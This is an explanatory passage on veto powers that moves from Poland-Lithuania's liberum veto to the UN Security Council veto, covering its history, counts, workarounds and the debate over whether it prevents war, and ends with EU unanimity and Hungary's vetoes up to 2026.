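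For the remaining vetoes he suggested a deterrent. If one deputy blocked a resolution that almost everyone supported, a special court of the most respected citizens would later have to either condemn him to death or award him public honours for life. Anyone who sold his veto would risk execution, while a deputy who was sure he was saving the country could still use his. But the court would have consisted of the people the deputy had defied, so one with a good reason to object might have been too frightened to do so.

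The American politician John C. Calhoun drew a more favourable lesson in *A Disquisition on Government* (1851). Calhoun defended slavery and wanted the slaveholding states to be able to block federal laws. He argued that each major interest should hold a veto, an arrangement he called the concurrent majority. Critics replied that no such government could function. Calhoun pointed to Poland, which had given every deputy a veto and still lasted two centuries, including its time of greatest power. *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule*, a blog post on the passage, presents his argument as a surprising second opinion on the standard story.

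Calhoun's two centuries include a long period before the veto took its final form. Until 1652, Sejms rarely failed, and an objection normally blocked only one law or the dissenters gave way. The victory at Vienna in 1683, which Calhoun cites as proof of Polish strength, came while John III could still get laws through the Sejm, and five of the six Sejms that failed in his reign met after it. Calhoun conceded that taking the principle to such an extreme had led to the country's subjugation. He blamed the opening it gave powerful neighbours, who used it to control the election of kings, and denied that the government had been too weak to last.

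## What has the veto stopped in the UN Security Council, and how have states got round it?

In Poland-Lithuania any deputy could stop the Sejm, and foreign envoys could usually find one willing to do it. The founders of the United Nations confined the veto to the five permanent members of the Security Council. These are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise military force, and all 193 UN member states have to carry out its binding decisions.

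### How a draft passes or fails

Decisions on matters of substance need nine yes votes and no vote against from a permanent member, a rule that comes from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. Procedural matters, such as what goes on the agenda, also need nine votes, but nobody can veto them.

A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain without blocking it. The UN Charter requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which, read literally, suggests that all five must vote yes. But the Council has let abstentions pass since 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain and the other members treated it as adopted. In 1971 South Africa argued at the International Court of Justice that a resolution on Namibia was invalid because the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had abstained. The court replied that UN members had long accepted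 such resolutions as valid.

Two votes on 11 March 2026 show how the rule works. Bahrain put forward a resolution on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan, which Iran had attacked during its war with the United States and Israel. It passed with 13 votes because China and Russia abstained rather than vetoing it. The Council then voted on a Russian draft that urged all parties to stop fighting. According to Security Council Report (2026), an independent research group that follows the Council, the draft failed with four votes in favour, two against (Latvia and the United States) and nine abstentions.

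A permanent member's no vote counts as a veto only when the draft has at least nine yes votes. The second result was therefore not a veto, because the draft had only four, although Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) and Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolution Urging Halt to Middle East Hostilities* (2026) both describe it as one. France, the United Kingdom and the United States also voted against a proposal to continue sanctions relief for Iran in September 2025, but their votes were not vetoes because only four members were in favour, as Mishra (2025) reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*.

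Any seven members can block a draft by withholding their support, because that leaves at most eight votes and a draft needs nine. A permanent member that persuades six others to abstain can therefore block a draft without the embarrassment of a veto.

### Why five states have it

The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the veto rule at Yalta in February 1945. The Soviet government had wanted a veto over almost everything, including disputes in which a great power was involved. Under the compromise, no power could veto procedural matters, and a country that was party to a dispute had to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully.

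Smaller states attacked the veto that spring at the San Francisco conference, which wrote the Charter. They said it violated the equality of sovereign states, and that a fixed list of permanent members would keep the UN from adapting as power shifted. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft. The conference nearly broke down when the Soviet delegation claimed a right to veto even the discussion of a dispute. Stalin dropped the claim only after President Truman's envoy raised it with him in Moscow.

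Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes the veto as the great powers' condition for joining the UN. The League of Nations, where any council member could block action, had faltered without the United States. The great powers also expected to supply most of the troops for any UN operation. In a joint statement, the governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference argued that nobody could expect them to take on such a duty under a decision they had opposed.

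Nobody tested the threat to stay out, and it was partly a bargaining position. But it was believable, since the US Senate had kept the country out of the League. The United States would have had a veto in the League too, so a veto was probably necessary to bring it into the UN but not sufficient. The founders' reasoning fits the insurance model of Daßler and colleagues, except that in the UN the strongest states demanded the insurance and the weaker ones joined without it.

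### How many vetoes, and by whom

Permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments from the UN's founding to the end of 2025, by Security Council Report's count. They cast five more on three drafts in the first eleven months of 2026, bringing the total to 325 vetoes on 267 proposals. In April, China and Russia both vetoed a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and in September they both vetoed one on monitoring sanctions against Iran. Russia alone vetoed a draft on Western Sahara in October.

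Other tallies are two lower because they leave out two vetoes of candidates for Secretary-General, which permanent members cast in private Council meetings in 1953 and 1996. The official records don't name the country in either case, although the Soviet Union and the United States later acknowledged the votes informally. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 318 vetoes up to September 2025, and there were no more that year. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (Procedure of the UN Security Council, 2026) uses the same method and counts 320 as of April 2026. That total matches Security Council Report's only by coincidence, because it omits the two private vetoes and includes the two cast that April.

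The table below starts from the April overview and adds the three vetoes cast since.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | On applications to join the UN | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 158 | 51 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 323 | 60 | 91 |

Permanent members have used the veto more when they were losing votes. Until the mid-1960s most UN members leaned towards the West, and the Soviet Union vetoed often while the United States never did. Dozens of former colonies then joined, the majority shifted, and the United States cast its first veto in March 1970. Since then it has vetoed more often than any other permanent member. This fits Payton's rule about minorities, that whoever expects to lose votes values a right to block.

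The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, with ten. The United States was then by far the strongest power, and few governments were willing or able to oppose it. Permanent members vetoed an average of 1.2 drafts a year from 1990 to 2014 and 3.7 a year from 2015 to 2024. In 2024 they vetoed seven, the most since 1986. Russia cast four vetoes that year, the United States three and China one. Permanent members vetoed four drafts in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the start of December.

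China's share of vetoes has grown. It has cast all its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia, but it often abstains when Russia vetoes alone. France and the United Kingdom last used their vetoes on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution that condemned the US invasion of Panama.

### What the veto has blocked

More than half of the Soviet Union's first hundred or so vetoes blocked countries from joining the UN, including Italy, Japan, Ireland and Finland. The Soviet government had little against most of these countries, but was retaliating because the Western majority would not admit Soviet allies in eastern Europe. Some countries were vetoed several times because they kept reapplying. In December 1955 the two sides made a deal, and sixteen countries joined on one day. Taiwan's government, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet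 Union responded by vetoing Japan, which joined a year later.

This was linkage on a large scale, and China has used the same tactic more recently. In January 1997 it vetoed sending a small group of military observers for Guatemala's peace agreement, because Guatemala had friendly relations with Taiwan. It dropped the objection ten days later, after talks with Guatemala.

In the 1970s and 1980s the Western powers used the veto mostly to protect governments with which they had economic ties or alliances. Between 1974 and 1981 France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. They argued that punishing South Africa would delay the end of apartheid. The Council still imposed sanctions on white-ruled Southern Rhodesia and an arms embargo on South Africa, its only two sanctions programmes during the Cold War.

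Sievers and Daws count 58 draft resolutions that permanent members blocked between 2000 and September 2025, most of them about two conflicts. Nineteen concerned Israel and the Palestinians, and the United States vetoed seventeen of those. Eighteen concerned Syria, and Russia vetoed all of them, ten together with China. A government with a close ally among the five permanent members can thus get much of the benefit of a veto without having one.

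The permanent members have also used the veto to protect their own military actions. France and the United Kingdom vetoed calls to end the attack on Egypt in 1956. The Soviet Union vetoed resolutions on its invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, as did the United States on Grenada and Panama, and Russia on Ukraine.

The compromise at Yalta was meant to limit this. Under Article 27(3), a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. India, the United Kingdom and Egypt abstained under this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951. States then stopped observing it, and one scholar has found sixteen breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina invoked the rule in 1960, when the Council discussed how Israeli agents had taken the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory, but states have rarely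 done so since.

When Russia vetoed a draft in March 2014 declaring the planned referendum in Crimea invalid, no Council member objected that it should have abstained. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own right to vote in similar cases. More states have complained since 2022, and in March 2026 Liechtenstein and thirteen others circulated a draft Assembly resolution that would define "party to a dispute" (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2026). The definition matters because a country can always claim that the Council is discussing a "situation" and not a dispute, or that the text belongs to the Charter's chapter on enforcement, where the duty to abstain does not apply. A permanent member that fully complied with the duty could therefore still veto sanctions against itself.

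### Vetoes that no tally records

By March 2026 the Council had adopted 2,817 resolutions, over ten times the number of vetoed drafts. This comparison understates the veto's effect, because sponsors often drop or weaken a draft once a permanent member signals that it will vote no. Diplomats call this the "pocket" or "hidden" veto.

The number of vetoes depends partly on how often sponsors insist on a vote. Suppose permanent members are prepared to veto ten proposals each year. If sponsors quietly drop nine, the Council records one veto, and if they drop only six, it records four, though it is equally blocked in both years. Part of the recent increase in vetoes may reflect this. Sievers and Daws noted in 2022 that some members had become less willing to hide the Council's divisions from the public. In its own defence, Russia has similarly told the General Assembly that sponsors often provoke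 a veto to make an opponent look bad.

The choice of the next Secretary-General is a current example. The Council recommends a candidate, whom the General Assembly then appoints. Before any formal vote, Council members hold secret straw polls, marking each candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion". Some rounds use coloured ballots to distinguish the permanent members' answers, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 9th straw poll for next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth poll, on 30 November 2026. According to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), she had eleven favourable votes, two more than she needed, but two permanent members were against her. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December. If Grynspan withdraws before a formal vote, counts of vetoes will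 not include the opposition to her.

Older cases are harder to establish. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action against atrocities. A private threat leaves no document, and the country that made it may deny it. Sponsors also often have more than one reason for dropping a draft. In March 2003 the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain dropped a draft resolution that would have cleared the way for invading Iraq. They blamed France, which had promised to vote no, but they probably also lacked the nine votes a resolution needs. Security Council Report proposes that a research institute systematically interview diplomats and record threats, noting who made each one, how, and what the abandoned text contained.

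### What an elected member's vote is worth

A permanent member can veto a draft resolution, so it never needs to buy other members' votes against one. But it may need nine yes votes to pass its own drafts, or enough abstentions to defeat a draft it opposes without using its veto. The elected members can supply both, and many of them are poor countries that depend on aid.

In a 2006 article, *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker used aid records from 1946 to 2001 to compare what each country received in its years on the Council with what it received in other years. They adjusted for changes in income, population and political system, and for years in which aid to all countries rose or fell. A country's aid from the United States rose by 59% when it joined the Council, and its aid from UN agencies rose by 8%. For a typical developing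 country, this meant about $16 million more a year from the United States and $1 million more from the UN.

If the money was meant to influence votes, it should have been greatest when votes mattered most. Kuziemko and Werker identified the important years by how often the *New York Times* wrote about the Council. In those years the extra aid was about $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN. Aid also rose in the year a country won its seat, stayed high during its two-year term and fell back almost as soon as it left. A lasting quality that made a country both popular with voters in the Assembly and attractive to donors would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Much of the increase in UN aid came through the children's agency UNICEF, over which the United States has long had great influence.

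The study doesn't show how many votes the money changed. Some recipients would have voted with the United States anyway, and members may have asked for aid without anyone offering it. In some individual cases the connection is plain. In November 1990 Yemen voted against the resolution authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat told its ambassador that this was the most expensive no vote he would ever cast, and the United States cancelled about $70 million in aid. The resolution had passed anyway, with twelve votes in favour.

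This differs from capture in the Sejm, where a foreign power could paralyse the state by winning over a few deputies. On the Council, money can buy support for a decision or help a permanent member avoid blame, but paying an elected member can't stop a decision that nine others want. Limiting the veto to a few strong states has made obstruction much harder for outsiders to buy.

### The General Assembly as a way round

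For most of the UN's history the main workaround has been to take a blocked question to the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto. The Assembly can discuss almost anything and make recommendations, but unlike the Council it can't order states to do anything.

The procedure dates from the Korean War. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because the government in Taiwan still held China's seat. The Council treated the Soviet absence like an abstention and recommended that members help South Korea. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began to veto further resolutions. In November the Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution by 52 votes to 5. If disagreement among the permanent members has stopped the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the resolution lets the Assembly take up the matter at once and recommend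 collective measures, including armed force. Either the Assembly or the Council can start the process. The Council needs nine votes to do so, and no permanent member can veto the decision because it is procedural.

The Council has referred eight crises to the Assembly this way, and the Assembly has used the procedure five times on its own initiative. The results can differ greatly, as two crises in the autumn of 1956 show. After France and the United Kingdom attacked Egypt together with Israel, they could not prevent the Council from calling an emergency session of the Assembly. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and set up the first large UN peacekeeping force within a week, and the two countries withdrew by the end of the year. The Assembly also demanded that the Soviet Union withdraw from Hungary, where its army was crushing an uprising, but the Soviet Union ignored it. The United States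 had put heavy financial pressure on the United Kingdom over Egypt, and no country was prepared to put comparable pressure on the Soviet Union.

The Assembly has recommended the use of force only once, in February 1951, when it called on states to help the UN operation in Korea. Scholars disagree about whether this added anything to what the Council had already approved. Otherwise the Assembly has mostly recorded opinion and set up bodies that don't need the offending state's cooperation. In March 2022, days after Russia vetoed a Council draft on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 states voted in an emergency session to deplore the invasion and demand a withdrawal, but Russia did not withdraw. The Assembly's demands for a ceasefire in Gaza did not stop that war either. Later in 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage caused by the war in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a separate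 organisation of European states, set one up in The Hague in 2023.

The Syria evidence mechanism is the clearest case of the General Assembly doing something that the Council could not. In May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution, supported by the other thirteen members, that would have referred the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court. In December 2016 the Assembly created an office to collect and preserve evidence of the worst crimes and prepare files for prosecutors. The office cannot charge or try anyone, so it is only a partial substitute for an international trial. It depends on suspects coming within reach of national courts that are willing to hear cases about crimes committed abroad. Prosecutors in several European countries have used its work. Syria's government kept its staff out of the country until Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

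### Making vetoes more awkward

Other initiatives leave the veto in place but try to discourage its use. Since April 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The Assembly adopted this rule by consensus after a campaign led by Liechtenstein. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among its 83 sponsors. These three had something to gain from the rule, since Russia had vetoed the first Ukraine draft two months earlier. It also changed little for them, because France and the United Kingdom had not used the veto for over thirty years and the Assembly was already debating Israel regularly in a standing emergency session.

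By the end of 2025 the Assembly had held thirteen of these debates. Permanent members don't have to explain themselves there, but every one that cast a veto has chosen to speak. The Assembly's president then sends the Council a summary. Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the October 2026 debate on the Iran veto, conceded that the procedure could not replace effective action by the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The procedure has not discouraged vetoes either. In its first three and a half years, permanent members blocked seventeen drafts and three amendments, a faster rate than in the decade before.

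Voluntary promises to limit use of the veto have had the same problem. In 2015 France and Mexico launched a declaration asking the five permanent members to give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have signed it. A separate code of conduct, with 130 signatories, commits states not to vote against credible action to stop atrocities while they serve on the Council. France supports both, and the United Kingdom supports only the code. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every veto since 1990, support neither.

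### Acting without the Council: Kosovo

In 1999 Serbian forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo, then a Serbian province. NATO governments expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto any resolution allowing force, so they bombed Serbia from March to June without asking the Security Council for one. Two days into the campaign Russia proposed a resolution condemning it, but only three of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour. In June Serbia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo, and the Council then placed the province under UN administration, with China abstaining.

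This workaround achieved its immediate aim more fully than any of the others. The Council's later decision also brought Russia back into the settlement. But the bombing had no clear basis in the Charter, and an independent commission led by the judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham called it illegal but legitimate. Other governments could use the same excuse, and in 2014 Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo to justify annexing Crimea. Only states with strong armed forces can act this way, and success gives them less reason to compromise in the Council.

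### Why the veto protects itself

Any formal change to the veto must go through Article 108 of the Charter, which requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members. Each permanent member can therefore block a change to its own veto. The Charter has no equivalent of the confederated Sejm in Poland-Lithuania, which could override the 1768 settlement by majority, as the reformers did in 1791.

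The Charter can still be amended when the permanent members accept the change. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen and to raise the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, leaving the veto unchanged. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. All four nevertheless ratified the amendment within two years, presumably because they did not want to antagonise the many new African and Asian members who had asked for it.

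Attempts to limit the veto by recommendation can also fail. In 2012 five small countries, among them Switzerland and Singapore, asked the General Assembly to urge the permanent members to explain their vetoes and refrain from using them against action to stop atrocities. The UN's chief lawyer advised that even this recommendation would need a two-thirds majority. The permanent members strongly opposed the proposal, and the small countries withdrew it.

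### Does the veto keep the great powers from fighting each other?

Defenders of the veto argue that the paralysis is worth it. If a majority could order action against a great power, they say, that power would leave the UN or resist, and the other members would have to choose between backing down and a world war. *Living with the Veto*, by Security Council Report, likens the veto to a safety valve that lets permanent members restrain what they see as each other's overreach. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a wrong decision could be so ruinous that a rule close to unanimity among the nuclear powers makes sense.

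The Korean War offers some support for the view that the veto helps prevent war between the permanent members. The Council authorised a major war against North Korea, a Soviet ally, while the Soviet Union was absent, and by the end of 1950 Chinese and American soldiers were fighting each other. But Truman had committed American air and naval forces before the Council recommended military help, so a Soviet veto would probably not have kept the United States out. No two permanent members have fought a full-scale war since then. Nuclear weapons are an obvious alternative explanation, and their effect is hard to separate from the veto's because the five permanent members have had both for most of the period.

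The veto can stop the Council from acting, but states can still act without its approval. In a 2001 article, *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, the political scientist Erik Voeten used this point to try to explain why the Council approved so many interventions in the 1990s, although its members still disagreed about many of them. In his model, a superpower bargains with other states that hold vetoes, but can act alone or with its allies if they refuse.

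A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the option of acting without the Council can weaken a veto. The possible responses to a crisis lie on a line from 0, doing nothing, to 10, a full military campaign. The United States wants 10 and Russia wants 2. If only the Council can act, Russia will veto anything above 4, because 4 is as far from what it wants as doing nothing is. If the United States could achieve 9 without the Council, but would lose money, lives and goodwill that it values at 3 points, acting alone would leave it 4 points worse off than its ideal. It would therefore accept a resolution at 6 or higher instead. Russia would rather have 6 than 9, so the two can agree on something between 6 and 9. Russia would have vetoed any such resolution if the United States had had no alternative.

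The threat to act alone has to be believable. If acting alone carried a penalty of 6 points, the United States would end up 7 points from its ideal, which is worse than a resolution at 4. Russia could then safely refuse to go any higher. The Council can therefore agree on force in a contested crisis only when somebody could act without its approval. This fits the 1990s, when the United States could usually act without that approval and permanent members vetoed few drafts.

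It fits Kosovo and Iraq less well, since in both cases the American threat was credible and the Council still did not agree. Perhaps the other powers doubted the threat until it was too late, or would have lost more support at home by approving an unpopular war than by letting it happen. The veto denied the United States the Council's approval, which made acting alone harder, but the United States accepted the added burden and went to war both times.

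The veto therefore probably restrains the great powers less than its defenders suppose, but it keeps the Council from worsening their quarrels by ordering action it could not enforce. Without the veto in February 2022, the Council could have ordered Russia out of Ukraine, but Russia is unlikely to have obeyed. A few days later, Russia ignored a General Assembly resolution, backed by 141 states, that demanded its withdrawal.

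The argument that the veto prevents war between permanent members is much weaker when one of them uses it to protect another state. Demands for a ceasefire in Gaza, which won fourteen votes in both June and September 2025, carried no risk of war between the United States and the other permanent members. Referring the Syrian war to the International Criminal Court in 2014 would not have risked such a war either, although trying to enforce a ceasefire after Russia sent its own forces to Syria in 2015 might have. Most of the drafts vetoed since 2000 have concerned these two conflicts, so much of the deadlock has done little or nothing to keep the permanent members from fighting each other.

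A narrower veto would still give the permanent members most of the protection they have now. In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada proposed that they should not block intervention to save lives if a majority supported it and their vital interests were not at stake. Each of the five would presumably have decided for itself which interests were vital. Even so, when world leaders at a UN summit in 2005 endorsed a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes, they left out any mention of restraint in using the veto, reportedly because China, Russia and the United States objected.

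## How does the European Union decide when every government must agree?

Each of the European Union's 27 member states holds a veto, but only on some subjects. On the rest, the others can outvote it. In the UN Security Council, five states hold a veto over every decision of substance.

### Two rules for the same ministers

National governments act in the EU through two bodies with similar names. In the Council of the EU, each country sends the minister responsible for the subject, and the ministers pass laws, usually together with the elected European Parliament. In the European Council, national leaders meet several times a year to settle major questions, normally by consensus. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes most laws.

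The EU adopts 80% of its legislation by qualified majority, according to *The unanimity trap*, a Euronews explainer by Heinz and Batista Cabanas. A qualified majority requires at least 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's people, but they are only three countries, so a law they all oppose still passes if the other 24 support it.

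The EU still requires unanimity for foreign and security policy, most tax law, the admission of new members, treaty changes, and the long-term budget, which caps spending for about seven years at a time. An abstention does not block a unanimous decision, but under qualified majority voting it has the same effect as a no, because a law needs a minimum number of yes votes.

Governments can sometimes pursue the same aim under either unanimity or qualified majority voting. In June and July 2026, some wanted to restrict imports from Israeli settlements. Nuttall (2026), in *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, reports that they tried to do this through trade policy, where a qualified majority can be enough, because foreign policy sanctions would have needed the agreement of all 27 members.

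### How majority voting arrived

The six countries that signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957 agreed that many decisions would move from unanimity to qualified majority voting in 1966. Before then, the Commission proposed a package on farm spending. France wanted the money for its farmers, but the package would also have given the Commission and the Parliament more power over the budget. President Charles de Gaulle opposed this, and he disliked the coming majority votes too. When talks failed at the end of June 1965, France withdrew its ministers from the Council for seven months, in what became known as the empty-chair crisis.

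The crisis ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg compromise. The six governments declared that when a member's very important interests were at stake, they would try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution that all could accept. France added that it believed the discussion had to continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement. The declaration had no legal force, but for about fifteen years ministers seldom voted on anything a government called vital, and the Council worked largely by consensus.

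In May 1982 the United Kingdom tried to use the Luxembourg Compromise to hold up the annual increase in farm prices because it wanted to pay less into the budget. The other governments did not believe that farm prices were a vital British interest, so they passed the increase by vote. The compromise had protected a member only as long as the others accepted that its vital interests were at stake, which was hard to do when the member was using its veto to win a concession on another issue.

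Three years later a summit in Milan considered whether to call a conference to amend the treaties. The United Kingdom, Denmark and Greece opposed it, but calling one required only a simple majority, and the Italian chairman put the question to a vote. All three attended the conference anyway and ratified its result, the Single European Act. The Act took effect in 1987 and introduced majority voting for most of the laws needed to create a single market. Margaret Thatcher, then British prime minister, accepted this because she wanted the market and expected protectionist governments to obstruct it law by law. She insisted on keeping unanimity for tax, where it still applies.

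Later treaties moved more subjects to majority voting, most recently the Lisbon Treaty in 2009. Governments gave up their vetoes first on subjects where they expected to win some votes and lose others, and where no single loss would be ruinous. This is close to what Buchanan and Tullock's model of external and decision costs predicts.

### Counting the vetoes

Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London, maintains the most cited record of national vetoes as part of *euverse*, a set of public dashboards on EU institutions. He describes the record as covering every member state veto on a Council file since 2010, collected by hand from public sources. Euronews (2026), which used his data, dates the count from mid-2011. By March 2026 the count had reached 48.

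Hungary cast 21 of the 48 vetoes, or 44%. Poland came next with seven, and Greece, the Netherlands and Austria had two each. The 26 governments other than Hungary's together cast fewer than two a year. Viktor Orbán was Hungary's prime minister for sixteen years from 2010, so the Hungarian vetoes in effect came from one government.

Like the tallies of Security Council vetoes, the count misses refusals that nobody announced or leaked. It also treats a blocked press statement the same as a blocked loan.

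According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban is gone, now the EU unanimity rule should go too* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service also tends to propose unambitious drafts that every government will accept, because it fears vetoes. Foreign ministers' joint conclusions have become less frequent and weaker. A study for the European Parliament, EPRS's *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy* (2023), concludes that the unanimity requirement has obstructed action on human rights, sanctions and missions abroad.

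### Hungary's vetoes, 2022 to 2026

Most of the Hungarian disputes had money in the background. In 2020 the EU prepared a law that would let it withhold funds from a country whose failings in the rule of law put the EU budget at risk. The law needed only a qualified majority, so Hungary and Poland could not veto it. They vetoed the long-term budget and the pandemic recovery fund instead, and lifted those vetoes when the other leaders promised that the Commission would not use the law until the EU's court had ruled on it. The court upheld the law in February 2022, and by the end of that year the EU was withholding large sums from Hungary. In August 2025 FIIA, a Finnish foreign policy institute, put the amount frozen since 2022 at almost €20 billion and described veto threats as Hungary's way of getting the money released.

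Russia invaded Ukraine in the same month as the court's ruling. The EU then began passing a series of unanimous decisions on sanctions and aid, each of which gave Hungary a chance to bargain with its vote.

| When | What Hungary held up | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | A ban on Russian oil | The EU exempted oil that arrives by pipeline and took the head of the Russian Orthodox Church off the sanctions list |
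| December 2022 | An €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies | Hungary let both through. The EU approved its €5.8 billion recovery plan and froze €6.3 billion of other funds instead of the €7.5 billion proposed |
| December 2023 | Membership talks with Ukraine | Orbán left the room while the others decided. The Commission had released about €10 billion to Hungary the day before |
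| December 2023–February 2024 | €50 billion in aid to Ukraine | Orbán gave way in return for a yearly debate on the aid and a possible review after two years |
| From 2023 | Repayments to members that sent weapons to Ukraine | The block was still in place in March 2025 |
| From February 2026 | A €90 billion loan to Ukraine | The loan was still blocked when Orbán lost power in April |

The bargain of December 2022 was unusually visible. *Hungary's blackmail attempts shows urgent need to drop national vetoes*, a press release by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, describes a single meeting of finance ministers at which Hungary announced that it would block the €18 billion. The ministers then postponed their decisions on the minimum tax, Hungary's recovery plan and its frozen funds. Six days later, governments settled all four issues together.

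The other links are harder to prove. The Commission said it released the €10 billion in December 2023 because Hungary had reformed its courts, and the European Parliament sued the Commission over the decision. Patrick Müller, a professor of European studies in Vienna whom Heinz and Batista Cabanas interviewed, says that Hungary tried to hide the connection between a veto and what it wanted in return. It had good reason to, because a government that admits to such a trade also admits that it has no real objection to the measure. Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026) point out in *Is the EU done with member states using vetoes* that the treaties contain no test for distinguishing a veto that protects a national interest from one used as leverage.

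Orbán did not always win concessions. FIIA finds that when important governments pushed back hard, they repeatedly persuaded him to drop his objections. In February 2024 he got almost nothing in return for agreeing to the €50 billion, after other governments had talked of using their powers over Hungary's EU funding and voting rights. Müller argues that the concessions made matters worse, since each one gave Hungary a reason to try again.

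Money was not always the goal. OSW (2025), a Polish institute that studies eastern Europe, notes that Hungary was the only member to reject the EU's common position on Ukraine, even though Slovakia's prime minister used similar language. Hungary also delayed renewing the sanctions, which required every member's consent every six months.

These disputes came to a head over the €90 billion loan. In December 2025 the leaders agreed to borrow the money jointly for Ukraine's needs in 2026 and 2027. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic did not want to share the cost, so the others exempted them in return for their agreement not to block the loan. *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, published by IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, took the summit as a sign that obstructing so large a majority had become too damaging for the countries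 doing it.

Two months later Hungary blocked the loan. The EU could borrow cheaply only if its budget guaranteed the debt, and extending the guarantee meant amending the rules of the long-term budget, which required all 27 votes. Orbán justified the veto by accusing Ukraine of delaying repairs to the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine and had stopped delivering Russian oil to Hungary. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute in Berlin, told Kiorri (2026, *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*) that she thought no member had ever before vetoed a decision after agreeing not to.

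At the summit in March 2026 Orbán refused again. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, said that nobody could blackmail the EU's institutions, and the German chancellor Friedrich Merz accused Orbán of disloyalty. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2026) linked the veto to the Hungarian election campaign, in which Orbán could present himself as defending households against foreign pressure. The larger risk, it argued, is that leaders will stop making compromises if they cannot rely in March on one made in December.

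Orbán lost the election in April. By June Ukraine and Moldova had moved forward in their membership talks after a two-year stall, according to The New Union Post's *EU enlargement and reforms to feature at the next European Council* (2026), and by October they had only nine chapters to go before the final stage. This suggests that one government had caused much of the delay. Benton (2026), writing three days after the election, asked whether the problem had been Orbán or the unanimity rule. The delay required both, since Orbán's opposition would have been only one vote in 27 under a majority rule, and a different Hungarian government could have let the decisions pass under unanimity.

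Human Rights Watch also warns that a foreign power can block the EU by persuading just one of its 27 governments. Russia and Prussia exploited the same weakness in the Sejm. Hungary's critics accused it of serving Russian interests, but Orbán had his own reasons, including cheap Russian energy, the frozen funds and an election, and a foreign power does not have to persuade a government whose interests already match its own.

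### Working round a veto

The simplest workaround is for the objector to leave the room. On 14 December 2023, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, did so while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. An absent member does not block a consensus, so he could let the decision through without supporting it. This works only if the objector cooperates. Orbán's absence also covered only one decision in a long series, and Hungary went on to block the next steps in the talks.

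The treaty has a formal version of the same idea for foreign policy, called constructive abstention. A government that abstains and makes a declaration need not apply the decision but must not obstruct it. If the countries abstaining this way make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population, the decision fails. Kiorri counts two uses. Cyprus abstained in 2008 when the EU sent a police and justice mission to Kosovo, and Austria, Ireland and Malta did so in 2022 when the EU began to pay for weapons for Ukraine. All four governments had scruples about taking part but were willing to let the others go ahead, unlike a government that wants to stop a decision or get something in return for agreeing to it.

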